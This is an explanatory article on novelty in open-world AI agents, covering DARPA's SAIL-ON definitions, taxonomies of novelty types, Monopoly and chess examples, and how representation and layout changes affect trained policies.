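# Novelty types for open-world AI agents: changes in representation, rules and environment, and why training on a fixed domain fails

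## What counts as a novelty for a trained agent?

In AI research, a novelty is a situation that breaks an assumption an AI system relies on, such as the size of a game board, the effect of an action or the aim of a task. The term is used mostly in research on agents, which are programs or robots that act repeatedly in an environment to reach a goal. An agent that plays chess better than any human may still be unable to cope if the board gains a column halfway through a match. The study of such cases is called open-world AI. Much of its vocabulary dates from 2019, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a research program on the problem.

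### Agents, environments and policies

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent as a combination of sensors, actuators, a store of knowledge and a policy, usually written π, that maps observations to actions. An observation is whatever the sensors deliver at a given moment, and an action is something the actuators can do.

The standard way to write down the environment is as a Markov decision process. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, gives it four parts, M = ⟨S, A, P, R⟩:

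- S is the set of states, the situations in which the environment can be.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P describes the transitions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward. R(s, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s.

At each step, the agent observes the current state, its policy picks an action, the environment changes state according to P, and the agent receives a reward. The return is the discounted sum of these rewards, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error to find the policy with the highest expected return.

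This formalism assumes that the agent can see the whole state, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that P and R stay the same over time. Researchers often relax the first assumption, in which case what the agent sees can differ from the actual state. A novelty most directly breaks the third assumption, called stationarity. Balloch also counts everything except the agent's decision-making as part of the environment, including the agent's body and sensors, so a bent wheel or a rotated camera is a change in the environment, even though an engineer would call it a fault in the robot.

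### Monopoly in its default form

Many worked examples of novelty use the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a simulator that runs the game and can alter it, starting from the four-player US version.

The Monopoly board is a loop of 40 slots. On each turn, a player rolls two fair dice and moves forward by the total. Most slots are properties, which belong to a bank at the start and which players can buy, sell and trade. Real-estate properties are divided into eight color groups. A player who lands on somebody else's property pays rent. A player who owns every property in a color group has a monopoly and can build houses and hotels there, which raise the rent steeply. Park Place and Boardwalk, the two most expensive properties, make up the blue group. Railroads have no color, and the payment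 for landing on one rises with the number of railroads its owner holds. Two slots charge a tax, and others make the player draw from one of two 16-card decks, whose instructions may help or hurt. Players collect $200 each time they pass Go, but this isn't enough to keep them solvent for long against the rents on a built-up monopoly. The last player who isn't bankrupt wins.

The state of this game includes the players' positions, cash and holdings. The actions include buying, trading, building and mortgaging. P combines the dice, the cards and the moves of the other three players, and a natural choice for R is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Since the opponents' behavior is part of P, an opponent who switches strategy changes the environment from the agent's point of view, just as a new rule would.

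Kejriwal and Thomas call the unaltered version the "default" game. Developers of game-playing agents normally assume that it will not change during play, so all variation comes from chance and other players' decisions. More generally, an agent's default domain is the unchanged version of the task on which its developers built or trained it.

### Closed worlds, open worlds and the 2019 definition

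Goel and colleagues call a world closed if agents know every concept relevant to the task in advance. In an open world, an agent can encounter kinds of things and kinds of change that nobody told it about beforehand. Default Monopoly is closed, even though no two games are alike. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), program manager Ted Senator illustrated the open case with chess. He asked readers to imagine that the board grew mid-game, or rooks began to move like bishops, or the goal became to capture all of the opponent's pawns. In the notation above, the larger board changes S, the new rook changes which moves are available and what they do (A and P), and the new goal changes R.

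The announcement launched SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from 2019 to 2023. The program aimed to characterize and measure novelty, build AI systems that act well in open worlds, and test those systems in several domains.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), followed a month later and contains the definition that most later work repeats or adapts. It defines novelty as "situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions." The "world" is a specified domain, such as chess or a visual classifier for automobiles, so a novelty need not be new to humanity or even unusual. For example, three dice are a novelty in a Monopoly game if the players have only ever used two.

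The distinction between implicit and explicit assumptions matters for trained agents. A programmer who writes the number 40 into a movement routine makes an explicit assumption about the board. A policy trained on millions of games may not contain that number anywhere, but it can still depend on the board having 40 slots, because every game had 40 and training never penalized the dependence. Anything that stayed constant during training can become an implicit assumption, and the designer may have no list of these constants.

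Definitions differ on whose assumptions count. DARPA's definition refers to assumptions in the agent's model of the external world. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) refers to the designer's assumptions and the scope of the training data. Goel and colleagues call something novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it already knows. These definitions usually agree, but not always. For example, a designer might foresee the third die but leave it out of training. No person would then be surprised by the die, but the policy would be no better prepared for it. SAIL-ON's organizers avoided the ambiguity by looking for novelties that neither the agent nor its designer could know in advance.

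Balloch defines a novelty more mathematically, as a sudden change that transforms a source process M into a target process M′. The change must be one that nobody could anticipate and the agent has never seen. The transformation matters because it guarantees that M and M′ have more in common than two tasks picked at random. For example, Monopoly played with three dice keeps most of its original rules, so an agent that discarded everything it had learned would lose mostly useful knowledge.

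*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to newer agents, which run on large language models and carry out tasks by typing commands at a computer terminal. In its simplest example, an agent's successful strategy saves a file to a certain directory and relies on that directory accepting new files. The experimenters then make the directory read-only without telling the agent, and leave the instruction and the test for success unchanged. The assumption belongs to that particular strategy, so an agent that saved its work elsewhere would never run into the problem.

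### Langley's problem statement

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) defines the task an agent faces when it encounters novelty. The agent starts with an architecture and enough expertise to perform adequately in a certain range of environments. It then gets limited experience in an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have made its performance worse. It has to find out when the changes happened and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance.

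His example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that engineers designed to work near the surface in a coastal area, where its expertise is reliable. It then enters a region with unfamiliar rock formations, kelp that can foul its propellers and predators that may attack it. Visibility may be poor, sonar reflections may be distorted, and currents may push it off course. Near a volcanic vent, it meets upward currents it has no model of and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries. A fully autonomous vehicle would recognize that these conditions fall outside its expertise and adapt fast enough to avoid disaster and continue the mission.

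The condition of "limited experience" excludes learning the new environment from scratch. Langley accepts that reinforcement learning could in principle deal with open worlds, but it needs millions of repeated runs, and a vehicle beside a volcanic vent has no simulator of the vent to practice in. He also assumes that changes are fairly stable once they occur, which justifies revising what the agent knows rather than making a momentary correction. Finally, he assumes that expertise comes in separable parts and that a change spoils only some of them, so repair should be quicker than relearning. This suits an agent with explicit models of sonar, currents and propellers, but it is far less obviously true of a neural network, where the same parameters may serve many purposes.

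Langley's statement is narrower than DARPA's definition in one respect, because it covers only changes that degrade performance. A shortcut that opens on the board also violates an assumption, but an agent that never notices it still performs as well as it did before, even if not as well as it now could.

### Neighboring problems

Several older lines of research deal with surprises in data, and it is easy to take novelty for another name for one of them.

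The mildest kind of surprise is a new sample from a familiar distribution. Classical machine learning tests systems on unseen examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. In Monopoly, rolling double six twice in a row is rare but possible in the default game, while a total of 15 is impossible with two dice. Kejriwal and Thomas call the first kind of novelty "distributional" and the second "structural". Structural novelty concerns what exists in the domain and which rules apply there, and the evidence for it tends to be a few discrete events that are hard to analyze with statistics alone.

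Concept drift is a change in a data distribution over time. For a stream of inputs X with labels y, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in the joint distribution p(X, y) as drift. Drift can be sudden or gradual, so speed does not reliably distinguish it from novelty, though people often describe drift as gradual and novelty as sudden. The standard classification includes abrupt drift, where the distribution switches at once; gradual drift, where old and new patterns overlap for a while; and incremental drift, where one pattern slowly turns into another. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the change in consumer behavior at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of sudden drift and the slow wear of machinery as an example of gradual drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes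 that some authors call the abrupt kind "concept shift" and keep "drift" for continuous change.

The kind of task better separates novelty from drift. Work on drift typically concerns a classifier that reads a stream of examples and must keep its predictions accurate. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, and a novelty may change what those actions do or what they are for. The line between structural and distributional change is still blurred. P is itself a collection of probability distributions, so every change of rules is in some sense a change of distribution. A rough test for structural change is whether things now happen that used to be impossible, such as the roll of 15. A die that becomes heavily biased fails this test, since every total it helps to produce was possible before. Kejriwal and Thomas nevertheless list the biased die among the novelties an agent may have to detect.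 They are right under DARPA's definition, because the fairness of the dice was an assumption.

Anomaly detection looks for observations that do not fit the expected pattern, for example to spot fraudulent transactions. An anomaly can be a one-off after which everything continues as before, and flagging it can be the whole job. When Langley's vehicle gets an anomalous sonar reading, it must also work out whether the sea has changed and what to do about it.

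Open-set classification is the closest related problem. An ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to one of the classes it was trained on, so it labels an unfamiliar disease as a familiar one. An open-set classifier can also report that a picture belongs to none of those classes. Holder and colleagues treat this as an example of an open-world problem within image classification. In 2019, DARPA objected that the techniques worked only on well-defined tasks, such as noticing letters among images of digits, and did not extend to changes of environment, task, context or goal while a system is running. A new class of object can violate an agent's assumptions, but so can a rule change, such as giving a chess rook new powers.

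### Detection, characterization and accommodation

Holder and colleagues divide the agent's work into three parts. Detection is noticing that the world has changed. Characterization is working out how it has changed. Accommodation, which many authors call adaptation, is regaining acceptable performance. Senator's 2019 description had a fourth step, in which the agent updates its model of the world after learning to respond.

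Langley's vehicle shows why characterization might be useful. Suppose the vehicle keeps veering to the right. A monitoring component compares this with the expected straight course and registers a discrepancy. The cause could be a cross current or a misaligned propeller. The current calls for a controller that compensates for moving water, while the propeller calls for a new model of the vehicle's own thrust. An agent that picks the wrong explanation may do well enough until the vehicle turns around, when a steady current would push it to its left but a misaligned propeller would still make it veer right.

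The three parts do not have to occur in order, or at all. Balloch points out that an agent can adapt without explicitly detecting or characterizing the change, for instance by continuing to learn from reward afterward. Some agents are resilient, meaning that they don't need to adapt because the way they act never depended on the assumption that failed. Training on many variations of a task can produce some resilience, but Balloch doubts that anyone could supply enough data and computing time to make adaptation unnecessary in complex environments. To tell these cases apart, experimenters compare a novelty-handling agent with a baseline agent that performs well in the default domain but has no mechanism for handling novelty.

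Retraining by developers does not count as the agent's own adaptation. Self-driving cars are the usual example. A fleet of identical vehicles collects data, engineers use it to retrain the driving software, and every car receives the new version. Holder and colleagues place this outside open-world AI, where agents must recognize and adapt to changes by themselves and in real time. People do much of the work of detecting and characterizing changes for the car, so its improvement is weak evidence of what it can do alone. The same rule applied in SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests, where agents had to begin reacting as soon as the novelty appeared and could not go offline to retrain.

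Excluding offline retraining is a choice about what to measure, and it leaves open whether retraining is good engineering. The choice also has practical reasons. Balloch observes that offline retraining requires data from the changed environment, which generally means that a deployed system has already been performing badly there while the data accumulated. That may be tolerable for a recommendation engine, but Senator was concerned with military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile territory, and he thought it impractical to collect anything like the millions of miles of driving data used for self-driving cars. An agent may still learn during deployment, and may even rewrite its whole policy if it can do so from the little experience it gets while it continues to act.

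## What types of novelty have been distinguished?

Researchers connected with SAIL-ON have sorted novelties in four main ways. DARPA's 2019 call for proposals contained a draft list of nine types. The builders of GNOME, the Monopoly simulator, used three categories. Langley described four kinds of transformation, and the program ended with a list of eight types. The lists overlap heavily, but the same change can fall under different types in different lists, which affects what we can conclude from an agent's success or failure on "a type of novelty".

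SAIL-ON's test domains ranged from Monopoly to image recognition. To compare agents across such domains, organizers need some way to tell when two novelties are of the same kind, and a shared list of types provides one.

### The nine types of the 2019 draft

Langley lists the nine types as object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. The list moves roughly from individual things, to how they affect each other, to the setting and purpose of the whole task. Of Senator's three chess examples, the larger board would probably come under environment, the rook that moves like a bishop under capabilities, and the new winning condition under goals.

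DARPA presented the list as an "initial prototype". It warned that the order might be wrong and that levels might be missing or redundant. It also noted that the list left out whether a change is local or global and how often novelties occur. Applicants could propose a different list if they illustrated every level of it in at least two domains. The teams that built the novelty generators were then jointly responsible for revising the list.

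### Class, attribute and representation novelty in GNOME

Kejriwal and Thomas found DARPA's definition of novelty good but very broad, so they narrowed it with a set of categories. The three categories they describe correspond to the first three types in the draft.

A class novelty introduces a kind of object or entity that is new to the game, such as a new type of building alongside houses and hotels. The paper also discusses extra dice under this heading, although a third die is only another member of an existing class, and it calls a biased die a borderline case. The distinction between a new class and a new member of an existing class was not important for the paper's purposes. It became more important later, when the program's guidance for novelty generators separated new types of object from "instance" novelty, meaning new objects of an existing type.

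An attribute novelty changes a property of existing objects. In one example from Monopoly, Boardwalk turns from blue to lime green, a color that no other property has. Boardwalk is now a complete color group, so its owner can build at once, and so can the owner of Park Place, the only blue property left. If both properties turn lime green, they remain a pair and the change hardly matters. An agent that cannot adapt could then keep playing, as long as its software accepted the unfamiliar color. Both cases are attribute novelties and involve almost the same edit, but only the first calls for a different strategy.

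A representation novelty is a change in how entities and features are specified, such as a transformed coordinate system. Kejriwal and Thomas consider it most relevant to visual domains, such as the physics game Angry Birds with the picture upside down. For Monopoly, they suggest scrambling the locations on the board. They also include "Swap and Extend", which stretches a chosen location over several slots. These Monopoly examples fit the definition poorly, because they change the positions of things as well as their descriptions.

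### Langley's four transformations

Langley described the environment in terms of four elements and asked which of them could change. The spatio-temporal setting specifies the dimensions and extent of the space, along with fields that vary from place to place, such as the salinity of seawater. Structures are the things in that space and their attributes, including "mental" structures, which are what agents perceive and believe. Processes change the structures over time. Constraints specify what can happen physically, what the other agents want, and which social norms apply to them.

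A novelty is a spatio-temporal, structural, process or constraint transformation, depending on which element it alters. Langley matched each of the nine draft types to some part of this description, and the examples below are adapted from his.

| Type in the 2019 draft | Langley's counterpart | Transformation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classes | Physical structures | Structural | A new species appears |
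| Object attributes | Physical structures | Structural | Objects acquire a texture |
| Representations | Mental structures | Structural | An agent detects different objects |
| Relations | Physical constraints | Constraint | A reaction requires a higher temperature |
| Interactions | Physical processes | Process | Hailstorms begin |
| Capabilities | Control processes | Process | Jumping becomes possible |
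| Environment | Spatial setting | Spatio-temporal | The space gets larger |
| Goals and context | Agent constraints | Constraint | Collecting samples becomes more important |

The match is looser than it looks in the table. Langley treats representation as something inside an agent, whereas Kejriwal and Thomas treat it as the way a game specifies its contents. In Langley's terms, their scrambled Monopoly board is a new arrangement of physical structures, and it does not directly change any agent's perceptions or beliefs.

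Conversely, none of the nine types maps to Langley's perceptual processes, which turn objects in the world into an agent's perceptions. A change to these processes could give a vehicle a blind spot, but someone who generated novelties from the draft alone might never think to alter a sensor.

### The program's final eight types

SAIL-ON's working group on novelty revised its list of novelty types several times. Holder and colleagues give the final version, with a chess example for each type. They use "volitional" for entities that act toward goals, such as an opponent, and "non-volitional" for everything else.

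| Category | Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Non-volitional entities | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | Volitional entities | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | Actions | Behavior of external agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static properties of relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
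| Multiple entities | Interactions | Dynamic properties of behavior that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements independent of specific entities | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | Objectives of external agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
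| Complex phenomena | Events | Series of state changes that don't each result from an agent's deliberate action | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

The main revision concerns representation, which the draft listed third, as a separate type. In the final version, every definition begins "new classes, attributes, or representations of", so representation has become one of three ways in which any of the eight types can be new. For example, a piece never seen before in chess would be a new class of object, and a limit on how many moves each piece can make in a game would be a new attribute. If the program started reporting squares as numbers from 1 to 64 instead of as a letter and a digit, that would be a new representation. GNOME's three categories therefore remain, but as descriptions of how something is new within each of the eight types.

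*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Every element of a domain must have attributes and be represented in some way, so it makes little sense to list attributes and representations beside the elements they belong to. This is tidier than the draft, which mixed parts of the world (relations, goals) with ways of changing them (attributes, representations).

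A drawback of the revision is that an experimenter can now cover all eight types without producing a representation novelty, whereas covering the draft's list required at least one. None of the eight chess examples is purely a change of representation. A report that an agent handled "all eight types" therefore doesn't show that the agent can cope with a mirrored display.

Of the other draft types, object classes and object attributes were merged into objects, while relations, interactions, environment and goals kept their names. The final version added agents and events, and it has no obvious equivalent of context. The draft's capabilities type most closely matches the final actions type, but the final version restricts actions to external agents. It is therefore somewhat unclear how to classify a change in what the tested agent itself can do, such as a rook that starts to move like a bishop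 for both players.

An intermediate version of the classification used "rules" for the category that the final version calls "environment". *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) defines rules as global constraints that affect all entities. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from a simulated air mission, including zones where nobody may fire and a delay between any order to fire and its execution. The name "environment" is less confusing, since six of the eight chess examples would count as rule changes in the everyday sense. It also covers conditions such as wind or darkness, which nobody would call rules.

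### Formal membership tests

Verbal definitions like these leave a lot to judgment, and the teams that generated novelties for SAIL-ON applied different standards. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) tried to fix this by turning each of the eight types into a test that a computer could in principle run.

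One formalism builds on PDDL, a family of languages for describing planning problems. It divides an environment into a domain and a scenario generator. The domain lists the types of object, the functions that describe their properties and relationships, and the actions, events and processes that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects. The scenario generator draws a starting state and contains the formula for scoring performance. A novelty is a sequence of edits that turns one environment into another. R-transformations edit the domain, and there are 30 kinds, such as adding a precondition or removing an event. T-transformations edit the scenario generator. The formalism's tests depend on the sequence of edits and the domain, not on any agent's experience, so that experimenters can give the same novelty to agents with different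 histories.

A change counts as a goal novelty if any of its edits replaces the performance formula, as the new winning condition in the chess table does.

The test for interactions shows the method better. Take the chess example in which a capture also costs the agent a piece, and suppose that this is the piece that made the capture. The default domain could describe positions with a function ON, which says whether a given piece stands on a given square. A capture then has three effects. The victim leaves its square, the attacker leaves its old square, and the attacker arrives on the victim's. The new rule deletes the third effect, so both pieces disappear. The test has four conditions:

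1. An edit must add or remove an effect of an action that exists in the default domain. This edit removes an effect of capturing.
2. The effect must concern a relevant function, which means that a precondition, a trigger or the performance formula depends on it. Legal moves depend on what stands where, so ON is relevant.
3. The function must link at least two entities. ON links a piece to a square, and both are objects.
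4. The action must still have some effect on the same function afterward. It does, because the victim still leaves its square.

The change passes, which agrees with the table of chess examples.

However, the result depends on how the experimenter described the domain. If the description treats squares as pairs of coordinates and gives each piece a yes-or-no property, CAPTURED, then the new rule adds an effect that sets CAPTURED to true for the attacking piece. CAPTURED involves only one entity, so the change fails the third condition. It also fails the other seven tests. For instance, the test for actions excludes any action that the tested agent's own type can perform, and both players make captures. A rule with the same consequences on the board is therefore an interaction novelty under the earlier description but belongs to no type under this one.

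Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that design choices in describing an environment have sometimes changed a novelty's type. They add that an agent that has learned its own description of the world may in effect classify a change differently from a human observer. This makes it harder to predict an agent's difficulties from the novelty's type, because usually nobody has written down the trained agent's description.

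A second limitation is that their language cannot express what an agent can observe. In their example, a robot gains or loses a GPS sensor. Neither the domain nor the scenario generator records which parts of the state the robot can see, so no edit to either can express this change. The same would be true of a rotated camera. The formal version expresses classes and attributes as types and functions, but it cannot express a change of representation that affects only what reaches the agent's sensors.

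The tests are more successful at separating environment novelties from event novelties, a distinction the verbal definitions leave vague. An environment novelty can involve an event that only background conditions and positions trigger. An event novelty needs at least one trigger from the background and at least one that actions can affect. In the example given with the tests, a cart must balance a pole. A jolt that shifts all poles every 20 time units is an environment novelty, while a traveling gravity wave that pulls only on moving carts is an event novelty. In the chess examples, pieces that advance every three turns are an environment novelty if the domain treats the turn counter as advancing by itself, because the change depends only on that counter. Captured pieces that return after a delay are an event novelty, because their return depends on both a clock and an earlier capture.

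### Changes that fit two types

The types in the final list are meant to be mutually exclusive, but the swap of rooks and bishops shows how hard this is to achieve. Holder and colleagues give the swap as their example of a relation novelty because it changes where the pieces start relative to one another. In the formal version, a relation novelty must involve a static function, one that no action, event or process ever changes. A chess piece's position changes whenever the piece moves, so the swap doesn't qualify. It does qualify as an object novelty, because changing the starting distribution of a relevant function that applies to objects is enough. Molineaux and colleagues illustrate object novelty with a very similar case, in which every cart starts out with a block nearby.

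A rearranged board counts as a representation novelty in GNOME, a relation novelty in the final list and an object novelty under the formal tests. All three classifications are defensible, because a new starting position involves objects, their relations and the coordinates that specify them, and each classification emphasizes a different one.

Chadwick and colleagues also accept that some novelties could fit more than one type, and they assign each to the type that fits best. In their air mission, an AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store defended by missile launchers. They class a launcher that becomes mobile as an action novelty, but one that becomes mobile and moves toward the jet as an interaction novelty. A broken sensor that sends nothing is a relation novelty, while one that sends false data is an interaction novelty. They class an enemy jet that appears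 mid-mission as an event, although it is also a new agent.

The scope of the "goals" category is unclear. Its definition refers to the objectives of external agents, and Chadwick and colleagues argue that changing the tested agent's own goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment. But in the chess example, the new winning condition applies to both players, and the program's guidance allowed the agent's own goal to change in some domains, as long as a teammate communicated the change. The label covers both agents that are told their new goal and agents that have to infer it from lost games, which is a much harder problem.

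The eight types are still useful as a checklist, because an experimenter who goes through all of them is unlikely to test only new objects. They are less useful for measuring agents, because teams may label the same novelty differently. If one team's relation novelties would be another team's object novelties, a difference between agents' scores on "relations" and "objects" might only reflect who did the labeling.

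Another approach is to choose novelties without hand-made types. In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues argue that designing novelties by hand introduces bias, and that success on such examples may not show that an agent can handle real surprises. Their program automatically applies 24 kinds of edit to a planning domain. For a standard planning problem about moving data through a network, they estimate that a single edit can yield at least 1,570,323 different domains. Most of these would be useless as tests, so the design includes filters to select changes that an agent could notice and learn from. The method replaces human judgment about types with random sampling, but the range of novelties it can produce still depends on the language used to write the original domain.

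### Does the order track difficulty?

One stated aim of DARPA's program was a theory of novelty with quantitative measures that matched how difficult a novelty was for AI systems. If the order of the types in DARPA's hierarchy had tracked difficulty, the highest level an agent could handle would have been a simple summary of its ability.

Langley read the draft order as a tentative ranking and derived a testable hypothesis from it: agents should recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes, which are structures, than from changes to interactions and capabilities, which are processes. He offered no data, but he explained that a fair test must specify the agent's task and use changes that bear on it. For instance, a new landscape color is a structural change, but it may have no effect on a robot that collects objects. Including it would make structural changes look easy only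 because this one was irrelevant to the task. Some structural changes also affect processes. A new density for an object, for example, can indirectly alter what happens when the robot tries to lift it.

Langley's second hypothesis concerned a dimension that DARPA's list omitted, whether a change is global or local. He expected global changes to reduce performance more than local ones but to allow faster recovery. For example, a change in the viscosity of the whole ocean disrupts nearly everything an underwater vehicle does, so it also produces plenty of evidence about what has changed. If he is right, difficulty has at least two measures, the initial loss in performance and the time to recover, and they can rank the same two novelties in opposite orders.

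Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built *NovPhy*, a test environment that comes close to what the first hypothesis requires. It uses Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They designed eight novelties, one for each type in the final list, and applied each to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling objects. They tested human players and 11 artificial agents on the resulting 40 kinds of novel task. They made sure that a task's novelty affected every possible solution, which deals with Langley's worry about irrelevant changes. Humans did far better than the agents. Some agents that performed well on the normal tasks did significantly worse on the novel ones, and the agents that could adapt usually did so more slowly than people.

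The design is better suited to comparing agents than to ranking novelty types. Each type has only one novelty, so a poor result on interactions could be due to interactions in general or to the particular one the experimenters chose. A test of Langley's hypothesis would need many novelties of each type, ideally drawn at random.

SAIL-ON's schedule also makes it hard to compare the difficulty of different novelty types. The version of the list in Doctor, Task and colleagues assigns objects to the program's first phase, and rules, goals and events to the third. The teams were developing their agents throughout, so the later types were tested on more mature agents. Differences in scores between phases would therefore reflect both the difficulty of the types and the teams' progress.

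Researchers who used the list soon stopped treating its order as a scale of difficulty. Chadwick and colleagues write that the levels increase in complexity in one sense, but that novelties at higher levels are not necessarily harder to detect, characterize or accommodate. SAIL-ON teams added grades of easy, medium and hard within each type, which would be unnecessary if type alone determined difficulty. For the missile launchers in the air mission, Chadwick and colleagues propose typical ranges of 50, 55 and 60 km for the three grades, all within the agents type. Molineaux and colleagues say that higher-numbered types may require more sophisticated models of the world, but they kept the word "hierarchy" only for historical reasons and left future research to determine which types are hard for which agents.

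Two examples in the chess table give reason to doubt the order. An opponent who takes more time per move is a novelty of the third type, and an agent that ignores the clock will play exactly as well as before. An extra column on the board is of the first type, but it could leave a program with a fixed eight-by-eight input unable to play. The two Boardwalk cases show the same problem within a single type.

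In their retrospective on the program, Holder and colleagues conclude that no clear set of variables determines a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities. The extra column illustrates the second point too, because a program that reads the board's width from a settings file and searches for moves by applying the rules may only need the new width entered in that file.

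## What happens when the representation, coordinate system or layout changes?

Kejriwal and Thomas define a representation novelty as a change in how a domain's contents are described, such as a new coordinate system. Their two main examples are an Angry Birds frame turned upside down and a Monopoly board with its locations scrambled. They posted their paper in July 2025, but it describes a system they demonstrated at NeurIPS in late 2020, so its categories reflect an early stage of SAIL-ON.

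Flipping the Angry Birds frame changes only what the agent sees. The pigs are in the same places and gravity still pulls everything to the ground, so an agent could recover completely by turning the picture the right way up before choosing a shot. Scrambling a Monopoly board can also change which square a player lands on after rolling a seven, and correcting the agent's view of the board would not undo that.

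### When only the description changes

In a pure re-encoding of a task, an agent that used to observe the state s directly now observes o = g(s). The map g is invertible, so g⁻¹ recovers the state from the observation. The states, actions, transitions and rewards stay the same.

A policy π trained on the default domain treats the new description as if it were the old one. In state s, it therefore takes the action that suited the old state g(s) resembles, which will often be wrong. A new policy, π′(o) = π(g⁻¹(o)), fixes this by first translating the observation back into the old description.

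Since g⁻¹(g(s)) = s, the repaired policy π′ chooses the same actions in every state as the old policy π did in the default domain. Those actions have the same effects as before, so the agent visits the same states and collects the same rewards with the same probabilities, and its expected return is unchanged. If π was optimal, π′ is too, because translating a better policy for the new observations back through g would give a better policy than π for the old ones.

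*Learning to Undo* (Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2026) uses a slightly more general version of this result. Its "undo map" only has to recover the old observation from the new one, so the new observation can contain extra information, as when a color image replaces a grayscale one. The old policy then keeps its value, but it may no longer be optimal, because a policy that used the colors might do better.

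An uncorrected policy can fail badly, as a small example shows. An agent moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10 and must stop at cell 7. It reads its position from a display, moves right if the reading is below 7, moves left if it is above 7, and stops at 7. This policy is optimal. Then someone mirrors the display, so that an agent in cell x reads 10 − x. The controls still work normally.

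| Starting cell | First reading | What the agent does | Final cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10 to 8 | Moves left | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | Stops | 3 |
| 4 to 10 | 6 to 0 | Moves right | 10 |

The agent never ends at the target, cell 7. If it starts in cells 4 to 6, it passes through the target without stopping, and if it starts on the target, it leaves, because the reading there is 3. Subtracting each reading from 10 before applying the old rule makes the agent optimal again from every starting cell.

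The agent still has to find out that the display is mirrored, and its readings may not be enough. Suppose the display is accurate but someone has swapped the controls, so that pressing "right" moves the agent left. Each press of "right" then lowers the reading by one until it reaches 0, just as it does with the mirrored display. No sequence of moves can distinguish the two cases from the readings alone. But the agent must respond differently, because the target is at reading 3 on the mirrored display and at reading 7 with swapped controls. If the controls were swapped and the agent "corrected" its display, it would end at cell 3 from every start. To tell the cases apart, it needs a reward or some other sign of where the target is.

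If someone mirrors the display, swaps the controls and also moves the target to cell 3, the old policy still works because the changes cancel out. *MIRROR* (2026) presents a method that learns such matching changes from recorded robot data. In its four tasks, the learned transformation of the scene comes with an adjustment to the robot's commands for movement in the horizontal plane, while the other commands stay about the same. If only the robot's camera has rotated, the robot should correct the image but leave its commands unchanged.

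### How large is the search?

If the simulator replaced the names of Monopoly's eight color groups with unfamiliar symbols, there would be 8! = 40,320 ways to match the symbols to the old colors. Identifying the right match takes log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits of information, or roughly 15 well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

How long the agent takes to find the new mapping depends on what evidence it has. If it can see prices, it can tell that the symbol on the two most expensive properties stands for blue, and it can identify the other groups the same way before the game starts. If it learns only from wins and losses, each game gives it at most one bit, so it needs at least 15 or 16 games and in practice far more. A policy that only checks whether two properties have the same color doesn't need to find the mapping.

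Other re-encodings range from much easier to much harder. If the agent knows that the display is either normal or mirrored, it needs one bit of information to tell which. If the simulator reports the 40 Monopoly slots in an arbitrary order, there are 40! possible orders, and identifying the right one takes about 159 bits. These figures also depend on which alternatives the agent considers, so the mirrored corridor takes one bit only if the agent already treats mirroring as a possibility.

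### When the layout changes

"Scrambling the locations" of a Monopoly board could mean that the simulator lists the slots in a new order while the players' pieces still move around the old circuit, which would be a pure re-encoding. It could also mean that the properties themselves move, which changes the transition probabilities P.

For example, Park Place and Boardwalk are two slots apart on the default board. A player on Park Place reaches Boardwalk on the next roll only with two ones, which has a probability of 1/36. If the scramble puts Boardwalk seven slots after Park Place, the probability rises to 6/36. An agent can't undo this change in the odds by relabeling the slots.

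Moving the properties need not hurt every agent equally. An agent that values properties by their prices and rents would lose little, because those numbers move with the properties, but an agent that has learned that slot 39 is worth buying would buy whatever is now there.

GNOME's "Swap and Extend" novelty has a larger effect. In the demonstration's example, it stretches each of the two tax locations over five consecutive slots. Kejriwal and Thomas report a tax of $200 per landing.

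Two dice move a player seven slots on average, so a player lands on any given slot about once in seven circuits. The expected tax per circuit is therefore 2 × 1/7 × $200 ≈ $57 with two tax slots and 10 × 1/7 × $200 ≈ $286 with ten. This estimate ignores jail and the cards that move players, but the difference is large enough that they matter little. A player whose only income is the $200 for passing Go gains about $143 per circuit on the default board and loses about $86 on the new one.

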